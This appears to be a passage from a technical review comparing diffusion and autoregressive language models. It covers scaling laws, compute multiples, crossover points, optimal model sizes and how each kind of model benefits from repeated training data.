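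Even with complete compute totals, the original model isn't a sufficient baseline, because further training by any method can change its quality. Reda and colleagues found that after about 167 billion tokens, continued autoregressive training had lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.5 per cent on generation tasks, 8.3 per cent on programming and 17.8 per cent on mathematics. At the same point, accuracy for TwoTower, the diffusion model, had fallen by 6.2, 10.5 and 11.3 per cent. TwoTower did worse than continued autoregressive training only on programming, so the new round of training itself probably caused much of the early drop in accuracy.

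DiffusionGemma's weights can generate text either from left to right or by diffusion, so the two methods can be compared at the same training compute, inherited and new. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the weights scored 79.8 per cent from left to right and 73.2 per cent with diffusion. The 6.6-point difference comes entirely from the method of generation. Gemma 4, from which the weights were converted, scored 82.3 per cent. The drop from 82.3 to 79.8 reflects the further training, but we can't tell how much of it was due to diffusion without a version of Gemma 4 that received the same amount of additional autoregressive training.

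## Whether the gap closes with scale

Most of the measured compute multiples come from budgets of 10²⁰ FLOPs or less, while Llama 3 405B was trained with nearly 4 × 10²⁵. How much extra compute diffusion would need at that scale depends on how fast each kind of model's loss falls as compute grows. Von Rütte and colleagues argue that diffusion can match autoregression at large scale and may overtake it. Researchers who trained both kinds of model side by side found that their losses fell at nearly the same rate, which would mean the gap does not close with scale.

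### Constant factors and exponents

Suppose that the loss follows a × C^(−α) for each kind of model, with exponents α_A for autoregression and α_D for diffusion. For a diffusion model trained with compute C, the multiple then changes as

compute multiple ∝ C^(1 − α_D/α_A)

Equal exponents therefore make it a constant factor, and a larger exponent for diffusion makes it shrink to 1 where the lines cross.

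The gap in nats is a poor guide because it shrinks whether the fitted lines converge or stay parallel. On the lines that Wang and colleagues fitted to exact likelihoods, full-text masked diffusion was 0.52 nats behind autoregression at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 0.40 behind at 10²⁰. Exactly parallel lines 0.40 nats apart at 10²⁰ would have been 0.48 apart at the smaller budget, so most of the narrowing came from the general fall in loss.

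### The case for convergence

Von Rütte and colleagues object that the original study of masked diffusion used one batch size and one learning rate for every run, settings that may suit some scales better than others. They trained 510 diffusion models with 25 to 567 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices. For each model size they tried seven batch sizes, from about 16,000 to a million tokens, with two or three learning rates each. The best batch size B grew as D^0.82, where D is the number of training tokens, and the best learning rate grew as B^0.34.

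To make this search feasible, they kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. In separate trials, lowering it at the end of training reduced the loss by about 2.45 per cent regardless of run length. A fixed percentage reduction lowers a scaling line without changing its slope, so keeping the rate constant probably did little harm.

The runs covered masking, uniform noise and three mixtures of the two:

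| Corruption | Loss exponent |
|---|---|
| Masking | 0.0496 |
| Mostly masking | 0.0509 |
| Balanced | 0.0512 |
| Mostly uniform | 0.0514 |
| Uniform | 0.0522 |

Loss fell faster with scale when the noise was more uniform. Two 3-billion-parameter models, one masked and one uniform, and the 10-billion-parameter uniform model had losses close to those predicted. The largest model used about 50 times the compute used for the fit. Uniform diffusion's loss was 3.2 per cent higher than masked diffusion's at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 1.7 per cent higher at 10²¹.

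Von Rütte and colleagues' explanation is that uniform noise gives the network little structure to work with, so the task is too hard for a small network to learn well but not for a large one. Since earlier work had found similar slopes for autoregression and masked diffusion, they reason that uniform diffusion, which has a steeper slope, could eventually outperform both. They also point out that their largest model lies on the scaling trend of DeepSeek's autoregressive models.

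The evidence that uniform diffusion gains on masked diffusion is fairly good. They processed their runs in four ways, using two methods of counting FLOPs and fitting the losses with and without smoothing, and uniform diffusion had the larger exponent each time. But the budget at which it would overtake masked diffusion is very uncertain. These are the crossing points implied by their four pairs of fits:

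| FLOP count | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Including attention | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters only | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The measured gap of 1.7 per cent at 10²¹ FLOPs is also slightly larger than the 1.4 per cent that their preferred fit predicts.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared masked and uniform diffusion directly and found a clear advantage for masking. When both models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 96 billion tokens, the masked model had a lower loss and did better on two benchmarks. However, the paper didn't evaluate the uniform model with its exact bound, and a comparison at one size can't show which model improves faster with scale.

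The comparison between uniform diffusion and autoregression is much weaker. Von Rütte and colleagues trained no autoregressive model and warn that their losses are not directly comparable with autoregressive ones. DeepSeek also used different text and a different tokenizer. At an exponent of 0.05, text that is 15 per cent easier to predict would lower the loss as much as using 16 times the compute.

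Exponents from separate studies don't establish whether the gap closes either. Uniform diffusion's 0.0522 is above the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for autoregression in 2020, but well below Wang and colleagues' 0.0618. The argument from similar slopes is also fragile. Von Rütte and colleagues read exponents of 0.0615 for masked diffusion and 0.0633 for autoregression from the charts in Nie and colleagues. Adding uniform diffusion's 0.0026 advantage over masked diffusion gives 0.0641, which is only 0.0008 above the autoregressive exponent and too small a difference to support a forecast.

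### Parallel lines in matched comparisons

Sahoo and colleagues found that masked, uniform and hybrid diffusion models have slopes close to autoregression's, as Gulrajani and Hashimoto found for continuous diffusion and Nie and colleagues found for masked diffusion. All three teams concluded that diffusion has a roughly constant handicap. Their evidence on slopes is more direct than the comparison with DeepSeek because each team trained its own autoregressive models on the same text as its diffusion models.

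The lines are not exactly parallel. In Wang and colleagues, the autoregressive exponent is 0.0618, and every diffusion variant has a larger one, from 0.0624 to 0.0659 with exact likelihoods. These are some of the multiples at each budget:

| Compute | Full-text masked diffusion | Block diffusion, b = 32 | Encoder-decoder, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 14.6 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 15.1 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
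| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 12.4 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

The multiple fell by 12 per cent for full-text masked diffusion and by 16 per cent for ordinary block diffusion. For the encoder-decoder model, it fell and then rose. The values for the smallest budgets are less reliable because they depend on extending the autoregressive line below its first measured point.

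Even a small difference in slope could matter to a large laboratory. With the fitted exponents, the multiple for full-text masked diffusion falls by about 14 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, which would take it from 12.7 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to about 5 at 10²⁶.

But the data can't support such a forecast. Wang and colleagues' budgets span only a factor of 17, so a 1 per cent error in the loss at one end would change an exponent by 0.0035, almost as much as the 0.0041 difference between the exponents for masked diffusion and autoregression. The shared batch size of 524,288 tokens could easily cause such an error, because by von Rütte and colleagues' rule the best batch size for diffusion would roughly triple over this range. Their objection to untuned runs therefore applies to all the recent matched comparisons, although nobody knows whether tuning would make diffusion's line steeper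 or flatter relative to autoregression's.

### The crossing point

Extending the fitted lines until they meet shows how little they reveal about convergence. With exact likelihoods, the lines for autoregression and full-text masked diffusion are

autoregressive: L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618)

masked diffusion: L = 57.87 × C^(−0.0659)

Setting them equal gives

C = (57.87/40.95)^(1/(0.0659 − 0.0618)) ≈ 10^36.6 FLOPs

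This is about 100 billion times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. At that budget, both lines give

L = 40.95 × (10^36.6)^(−0.0618) ≈ 0.22 nats per token

A model with this loss would in effect give the correct next token a probability of 80 per cent every time, but real text is not that predictable. The refitted Chinchilla formula puts the irreducible loss at 1.82 nats, though for different text and a different tokenizer, and Wang and colleagues' data suggest a floor of around 1.5. Their autoregressive line drops below 1.5 nats at about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so it becomes implausible more than 13 orders of magnitude before the crossing.

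The crossing point also depends on how the models are scored. Scoring the same trained models with the likelihood bound changes masked diffusion's line to L = 49.93 × C^(−0.0623) and moves the crossing from about 10³⁷ FLOPs to about 10¹⁷². The published exponents have four decimal places, and changing the last digit of their difference by one would move the second crossing to 10¹⁴⁴ or 10²¹⁵ FLOPs. Both the 10³⁷ and 10¹⁷² figures are meaningless as forecasts.

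### Curves with a floor

For their check beyond the fitted range, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, Wang and colleagues trained autoregressive models and encoder-decoder block diffusion models, each at three sizes near the predicted best. For the diffusion models they also tried three ways of dividing the layers. These are the losses in nats per token:

| Model | Forecast | Measured | Forecast gap | Measured gap |
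|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 2.223 | 2.247 | – | – |
| Encoder-decoder, b = 16 | 2.480 | 2.508 | 0.257 | 0.262 |
| Encoder-decoder, b = 32 | 2.517 | 2.544 | 0.294 | 0.297 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion's disadvantage persists at larger budgets because the gaps were close to the forecasts. That fairly describes the gap in nats, but the compute multiple seems to have grown. Using the autoregressive line to find the compute that matches each measured diffusion loss, as the team did at smaller budgets, gives multiples of about 7.1 for b = 16 and 8.9 for b = 32, compared with 6.3 and 7.8 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

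The test left out full-text masked diffusion and ordinary block diffusion, which had the best chance of catching up because their multiples had been falling.

All three losses were about 1.1 per cent above their forecasts, which is what a floor would produce. A floor also changes the meaning of the slopes. For a curve L = E + a × C^(−α), the slope on logarithmic axes at any point has the size

apparent exponent = α × (L − E)/L

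The fraction (L − E)/L is larger for a model with a higher loss. Two families with the same α and the same floor will therefore have different apparent exponents, and the worse family will appear to be catching up.

In the middle of Wang and colleagues' range, the autoregressive loss is about 2.59 nats and the full-text masked loss about 3.05. With a floor of 1.5 nats, the share of the loss above the floor is 0.42 for autoregression and 0.51 for masked diffusion. If both families approached the floor at the same rate, masked diffusion's line would be about 20 per cent steeper. It is only 7 per cent steeper, which suggests that masked diffusion approaches the floor more slowly than autoregression.

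Wang and colleagues fitted curves with one shared floor to eight of their model variants, using only the five original budgets. The last column here follows from the exponents:

| Floor | Typical error of the fit | Autoregressive exponent | Encoder-decoder exponent, b = 16 | Change in multiple for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0059 | 0.062 | 0.063 | −6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0041 | 0.101 | 0.097 | +10% |
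| 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.115 | 0.108 | +15% |
| 1.5 | 0.0031 | 0.147 | 0.131 | +28% |
| 1.8 | 0.0039 | 0.203 | 0.167 | +50% |

Diffusion slowly gains on autoregression if the fits have no floor, but falls further behind with any of the floors in the table. The best fit has a floor of about 1.5 and predicts the three losses at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to within 0.007 nats. But floors between 1.2 and 1.8 fit the original budgets nearly as well, and Wang and colleagues don't think the data are sufficient to choose one. They keep the straight-line fits and treat the exponents as valid only within the measured range.

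Diffusion and autoregressive models are only assumed to have the same irreducible loss. Von Rütte and colleagues conclude that diffusion could overtake autoregression at very large scale because its irreducible loss is smaller, but their fits don't show that it is. When they included a term for irreducible loss, fits to the smoothed data put it at or near zero for all five kinds of noise, so they dropped the term. They also had no autoregressive fit of their own to compare against.

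Ni and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to masked diffusion models and got

L(N, D) = 2.41 + 798.6/N^0.379 + 4,605/D^0.378

They compare the floor of 2.41 with the 1.69 originally published for Chinchilla, and attribute the difference to the likelihood bound. If the floor were that much higher, no amount of compute would let diffusion models match autoregressive ones. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, an autoregressive model reaches 2.41 nats with about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

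There are good reasons to doubt this. The two floors come from different text and tokenizers, so they can't be compared directly. Ni and colleagues also fit models trained repeatedly on the same data, where they found a negligible floor and dropped it from the fit. The bound itself doesn't require a higher floor, since for a perfect predictor it would equal the entropy of the text. Real networks might never come that close, but a fit can't establish this when its lowest losses are far above the floor.

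### The best size and amount of data

The teams also seem to disagree about how large a diffusion model should be for its compute budget. Nie and colleagues found that the best masked model had about half the parameters of the best autoregressive model. Sahoo and colleagues found the same for masked, uniform and hybrid diffusion, and their lower-variance training loss made the best masked models even smaller.

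Wang and colleagues' published losses broadly agree. At 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, fitting parabolas to them gives a best size of about 67 million parameters for masked diffusion and 180 million for autoregression. At 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best sizes are about 410 million and 790 million.

Ni and colleagues report instead that diffusion needs two to five times as much data. They ran an IsoFLOP sweep on nine budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs and found

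N = 0.0216 × C^0.514 and D = 7.7 × C^0.486

They describe the two-to-five range as a comparison at equal compute, but their table compares models of equal size. For example, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters should train on 93.5 billion tokens and an autoregressive one on 20.2 billion, so the diffusion model also uses 4.6 times the compute. At equal compute, the diffusion model's higher ratio of tokens to parameters comes from both a smaller model and more data. For LLaDA's budget of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, the formulas give 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, while the autoregressive rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 30 billion parameters and 0.6 trillion tokens. "Half the size" and "two to five times the data" are therefore largely the same finding.

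Von Rütte and colleagues disagree with this finding about how the best size grows, but not about what it is at small scale:

| Law | N at 10²⁰ FLOPs | D at 10²⁰ FLOPs | N at 10²² FLOPs | D at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.9 billion | 18 billion | 9 billion | 180 billion |
| Ni and colleagues, masked | 0.4 billion | 40 billion | 4.4 billion | 380 billion |
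| Von Rütte and colleagues, masked | 0.5 billion | 27 billion | 8–9 billion | 200 billion |

The figures are approximate because the teams count parameters and FLOPs differently. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the optimal model size under both diffusion laws is about half the autoregressive size. At 10²², it is still about half under one law but nearly the full autoregressive size under the other. This conflict is real and comes from the exponents. Von Rütte and colleagues found that compute per token, their measure of size, should grow as C^0.566 for masked diffusion and C^0.589 for uniform diffusion.

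They conclude that model size should grow faster for diffusion than for autoregression, which would make diffusion less dependent on data. But the autoregressive exponents behind this conclusion, 0.46 to 0.52, come from other studies, and some autoregressive studies have found values as high as 0.58 for reasons unrelated to diffusion. The exponents they read from Nie and colleagues' charts are 0.634 for masked diffusion and 0.644 for autoregression, both from the same set-up. Both are high, possibly because that study used a fixed batch size and left out the vocabulary matrices, but they are no evidence that diffusion needs faster growth.

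The claim that uniform diffusion needs more parameters and less data than masked diffusion also depends on whether von Rütte and colleagues smooth the results of their runs. The size exponent for uniform diffusion is higher than for masked diffusion with smoothing, but lower without it (0.545 versus 0.555). They consider the unsmoothed fits less reliable because they tested only five model sizes.

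These differences change the compute multiple modestly. Under Ni and colleagues' formula, a diffusion model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs at the best autoregressive size, 2.9 billion parameters, would need about 27 per cent more compute to match one trained at the best diffusion size. A study that copied the autoregressive sizes would overstate a multiple of 13 as about 16 or 17.

Bethune and colleagues provide another law, from 262 masked diffusion models trained on equal shares of text, image-text and audio-text data. Their budgets reached 10²² FLOPs, higher than in the other sweeps. The best size grew as C^0.55 and the best number of tokens as C^0.45, which gives

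D = 7,754 × N^0.84

The best number of tokens per parameter falls as the diffusion models grow, and Bethune and colleagues describe them as asymptotically more data-efficient than autoregressive models. But the ratio starts so high that this hardly matters in practice. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 480 billion tokens, compared with 60 billion under the autoregressive rule of 20 tokens per parameter. On this formula, the ratio would fall to 20 only at around 10¹⁶ parameters, thousands of times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Images and audio may account for part of the difference, since the fitted loss combines them with text.

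## Repeated data and the point where diffusion overtakes

The compute multiples so far come from experiments where more compute always came with more text. A developer who has run out of new text can add compute only by enlarging the model or by making more passes over the same text, called epochs. Autoregressive models soon stop gaining from further epochs and then get worse. Masked diffusion models can keep improving for hundreds of epochs, and with enough compute they reach a lower loss than autoregressive models trained on the same text.

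In the single-epoch figures, 16 times the compute means about four times the parameters and four times the tokens under a balanced split. If a diffusion model can get those extra tokens by repeating text it has already seen, it needs more compute than an autoregressive model but not more text.

### What a repeated token is worth

The standard results for autoregressive models come from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4, a collection of English web text. Some runs lasted 1,500 epochs.

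One experiment held model size and compute fixed and varied only the share of the text that was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. On Wang and colleagues' autoregressive line, that difference is equivalent to wasting about 8 per cent of the compute. Repetition made no significant difference to a 4.2-billion-parameter model's scores on 19 language tasks up to about four epochs, after which the scores fell.

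To describe this decline, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with the effective data D′, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. The first pass counts in full, and each later pass is worth slightly less than the one before. For U unique tokens and E epochs, the sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R*))

The constant R* sets how slowly repeated data loses value. The fit gave an R* of about 15, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous one, and the sixteenth is worth 37 per cent of the first. However long training lasts, D′ can't exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text.

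The full formula discounts surplus parameters in the same way, and they lose value faster than repeated tokens do. When text is scarce, more of the extra compute should therefore go into epochs than into model size. In a test of this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommends reached a lower loss.

In the formula, the loss can level off but never rise. Real autoregressive models overfit, learning the training text so closely that they get worse at predicting new text. At 44 epochs, the loss of some models rose partway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted.

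### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human-written text. Epoch AI thought it plausible that developers would exhaust this text before 2027, though elsewhere in the document it gives the date as before 2030. No model with a published figure comes close to using that much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a third of the low estimate.

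The central estimate of 300 trillion comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Heavy over-training would bring the date forward.

That figure already allows for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied their estimate by two to five because autoregressive models can train for several epochs without much harm. The amount of unique text would then be roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens. Models that could benefit from a hundred epochs would have a far larger effective stock of data.

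Diffusion is only one possible response to a shortage of human text. Epoch AI expects synthetic text, or images, video and audio, to keep datasets growing until 2030 even if human text runs out.

### Repetition in diffusion models

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues fitted the same formula to masked diffusion. They trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of C4. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, and training lasted up to 800 epochs. Both kinds used the same network, apart from the direction of attention, and the same training settings, which came from Muennighoff and colleagues and may slightly favour autoregression. These are the results for 100 million unique tokens:

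| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the compute-optimal point for one epoch | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Lowest loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs at the lowest loss | 50 | 500 |
| Compute of the best model | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

The autoregressive models overfitted when trained for more than about 50 epochs, while the diffusion models were still improving in the longest runs. The diffusion models' lead of 0.16 nats is probably an underestimate, because their loss is an upper bound. Reaching that lead took 29 times the compute. The best diffusion model also had a lower loss on four other text datasets, by 0.03 nats on TinyStories and by 0.44 on WikiText.

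The one-epoch losses mean little because one pass over 100 million tokens, in batches of 524,288, allows only about 190 updates. The diffusion model's loss was 10.65 at that point, and pure guessing would give 10.8, so it had learned almost nothing. Its fall to 3.55 therefore exaggerates how much it gained from repeating the data rather than from more updates.

The fits gave an R* of about 513 for diffusion and 32 for autoregression. (A table in the same paper has 494 and 31, which makes little difference.) This is what the formula implies for a dataset of 1 billion unique tokens, in billions of fresh tokens:

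| Epochs | Autoregressive, R* = 15 | Autoregressive, R* = 32 | Diffusion, R* = 513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 31.5 | 91.0 |
| 500 | 16.0 | 32.9 | 320 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 33 | 514 |

After 100 epochs, the repeated text is worth 91 billion fresh tokens to a diffusion model and about 32 billion to an autoregressive one. Each figure is relative to the same kind of model trained on fresh data, and diffusion needs more fresh tokens to reach a given loss, so the nearly threefold difference doesn't mean the diffusion model is better by that factor.

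The autoregressive constant is also uncertain. Prabhudesai and colleagues got 32, about twice the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues had found with the same formula, text collection and training settings. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' fits, the formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the diffusion losses but only 76 per cent in the autoregressive ones, probably because it has no term for overfitting. The diffusion constant, 513, is too far above both autoregressive values for this uncertainty to account for the difference.

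### The critical compute

To find where diffusion overtakes, Prabhudesai and colleagues set the two fitted loss formulas equal for each amount of unique text. The budget at which they meet, the critical compute, follows a power law:

C_crit ≈ 192 × U^2.174

Here C_crit is in FLOPs and U in tokens. For comparison, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a budget of 0.3 × U² for a single pass over the same text:

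| Unique tokens | One compute-optimal epoch | Critical compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 16,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 23,000 |
| 10 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 35,000 |
| 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 52,000 |
| 1 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 78,000 |

A ratio of 16,000 corresponds, for example, to a model 125 times the usual size trained for 125 epochs. The figure is so large partly because autoregressive models also gain a great deal from training beyond one epoch. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model used about 1,400 times the one-epoch budget. Diffusion matched that model's loss at about 11 times its compute and reached its own lowest loss at 29 times.

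Because the exponent is slightly above 2, the ratio rises by about 50% with each tenfold increase in text. But the fit covers only a fourfold range of unique data, from 25 to 100 million tokens, so the lower rows of the table are long extrapolations.

The team also trained one larger diffusion model, with 2.3 billion parameters, for 130 epochs on 500 million unique tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a little over half the critical compute. The model was still improving when the team stopped for lack of resources, and it already did better than the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 79.1 per cent against 67.8, but on several of the other tests both models were close to chance.

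### Crossovers with larger models and datasets

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose group had derived a Chinchilla-style law for masked diffusion, also studied repeated data in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained pairs of autoregressive and diffusion models of equal size on equal numbers of tokens and looked for the crossover, the point in training after which diffusion does better.

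When 1-billion-parameter models were trained on a total of 96 billion tokens, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones if the training data contained between 0.5 and 1.5 billion unique tokens. With more unique data, diffusion had not yet overtaken when training ended. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion, from which Ni and colleagues conclude that diffusion is more than three times as data-efficient.

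Further experiments used 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs:

| Change | Effect on the crossover |
|---|---|
| More unique text | Later |
| Better text | Slightly later |
| Larger models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters | Earlier |
| Mixture of experts, 8 billion parameters with 1 billion active | Between the dense 1- and 8-billion-parameter models |

Increasing model size moved the crossover partly because larger autoregressive models did worse. An autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters overfitted sooner and scored lower than one with 1 billion, whereas diffusion models improved with size. The smallest diffusion model beat every autoregressive model in this experiment. However, the smallest autoregressive model also had 1 billion parameters, about 20 times the compute-optimal size for a single pass over this much text. Autoregressive models did better as they shrank towards 1 billion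 parameters, so an even smaller one might have scored higher.

The largest test was on computer code. The team trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python, for about 150 epochs, or a total of 1.5 trillion tokens. On MBPP, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training, but on HumanEval it did so only near the end. Ni and colleagues suspect that the test format explains the difference, because the MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt included none.

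These crossovers occurred at much less compute than the critical-compute formula predicts. The code models used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs each, while the formula predicts a crossover at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for 10 billion tokens, about 70 times as much. Code may depend less on left-to-right order than web text does, and comparing models of equal size means the autoregressive models are too large for the data. The two papers also use different criteria for the crossover, loss in one and mainly benchmark scores in the other.

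Whether models are compared by loss or by benchmarks matters because overfitting affects the two differently. Suppose, for illustration, that an autoregressive model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a loss of 2.0 nats and a wrong one 2.5, and that after more epochs the losses are 2.3 and 3.1. Both answers have become less likely, so the loss is worse, but the gap between them has grown from 0.5 to 0.8 and the model picks the right answer more reliably. Ni and colleagues observed this pattern in a model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Rising loss can therefore make an autoregressive model seem to have stopped improving while its answers are still getting better.

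To test the limits of repetition, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56 per cent on HellaSwag and 33 per cent on MMLU, while an autoregressive model scored 41 and 29. Chance is 25 per cent on both tests, so the MMLU result is weak. Repetition gets more out of a small dataset but does not replace a large one. iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens, scored 76.6 and 74.8.

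Diffusion models do eventually overfit. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, their loss began to rise when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. The rise came later with more unique text and earlier with larger models. An R* of 513 therefore applies only to the range that Prabhudesai and colleagues measured. The formula implies that further epochs never do harm, which is false for both diffusion and autoregressive models.

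### Why repetition helps diffusion more

An autoregressive model trains on the same predictions every time it sees a sentence. For "The cat sat down", there are four. A masked diffusion model has 32 possible predictions for the same sentence because different words are hidden each time, so repeating the sentence seldom repeats the exact training task. Everyone in this debate accepts that this variety helps, but they disagree about which part of it matters and whether an autoregressive model can have it too.

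Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute diffusion's advantage on repeated data to the variety of token orders it trains on. They trained autoregressive models on text in several fixed orders, made by perturbing the left-to-right order to varying degrees, and tested them from left to right. Each additional order lowered the loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, a 278-million-parameter model came close to diffusion after 100 epochs.

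Ni and colleagues name three causes: learning to predict in any order, spending more computation on each piece of text, and the noise that masking adds to the data. They could isolate only the noise. They hid some of the input tokens from a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model while still training it to predict every next token, and its benchmark scores rose. Hiding 10 per cent worked best, but heavy masking ruined the model. Dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero during training, also helped. Neither method raised the scores to diffusion's level.

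Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. One of them combined corrupted input, as in diffusion, with the ordinary autoregressive loss. Its validation loss and test scores were almost identical to those of the full diffusion model. Others kept the clean input and used stronger regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting:

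| Training method | Average score on six tests, per cent |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, corrupted input | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, 10 per cent dropout in the feed-forward networks | 51.3 |

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. The usual strength of 0.1 did not stop the autoregressive model from overfitting, but a strength of 0.5 was enough for the model to beat diffusion, and a little dropout worked even better.

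If corrupted input alone can match diffusion, learning to predict in any order is not essential. The model with corrupted input always predicts the next token, but from varying parts of the text before it. For the four-word sentence, this gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different predictions, compared with four for autoregression and 32 for masked diffusion. The experiment with 16 orders may have worked for a similar reason, since shuffling the text also changes which words the model predicts from.

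The conflict between the two dropout results is harder to resolve. The experiments differ in several respects:

| | Ni and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Unique tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter | 1 | 5 |
| Epochs | 96 | 120 |
| Share of input hidden | Fixed for each model, 10 to 90 per cent | Random for each text, 0 to 100 per cent |
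| Best regularised autoregressive model | Worse than diffusion | Better than diffusion |

The random share may explain the results for input noise. A model that always has 90 per cent of its input hidden is never trained on nearly complete text, whereas one with a varying share is trained on everything from clean to almost empty text. The random share can't explain the results for dropout, because both teams tried a rate of 10 per cent. The most likely reason for those results is the amount of text. Overfitting is a more serious problem with one unique token per parameter than with five, so mild regularisation may not be enough. No experiment has tested this by varying the amount of text and tuning the regularisation each time.

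Gao and colleagues' evidence is also limited. Diffusion beat plain autoregression by only 1.3 points in their tests, so there was little advantage to explain. Nearly half of dropout's lead over diffusion comes from one test, Lambada, which suits a model trained to continue text because the task is to predict the last word of a passage.

Even so, the result weakens the earlier comparisons. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their models with a weight decay of 0.1, the setting that proved too weak. They did try regularising an autoregressive model with 140 million parameters by hiding input tokens or dropping attention weights, and neither lowered the loss. But attention dropout brought little improvement in Gao and colleagues' tests either, and Prabhudesai and colleagues did not try dropout in the feed-forward networks, which worked best in those tests. Diffusion clearly uses repeated text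 better than an ordinary autoregressive model does, but it is not yet known whether it beats a well-regularised one.

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (Noël, 2026) offers an openly speculative account that fits the results on both sides of the crossover. Left-to-right prediction may be the quickest way to learn from abundant text, while guessing words out of order may teach a model things it would never otherwise learn from a small dataset. On this view, masking is one of many ways to withhold information, and nobody has shown that it is the best.

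### What the advantage costs, and who would pay it

With 100 million unique tokens, diffusion took 29 times the training compute of the best autoregressive model to gain its advantage. Ni and colleagues estimate from preliminary experiments that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times the compute to reach its full potential, though the exact figure depends on model size and the amount of text. The comparison is with an autoregressive model that stops training when it stops improving. If the hardware would otherwise sit idle, the extra compute may be worthwhile.

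The largest current runs are far from this regime. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At that budget, diffusion would win only with fewer than about 230 billion unique tokens, according to the critical-compute formula. OpenAI hasn't published its token count, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion tokens with about a hundredth of the compute. If the formula puts the crossover compute 70 times too high for all text, as it seems to for code, the limit rises only to about 1.6 trillion tokens.

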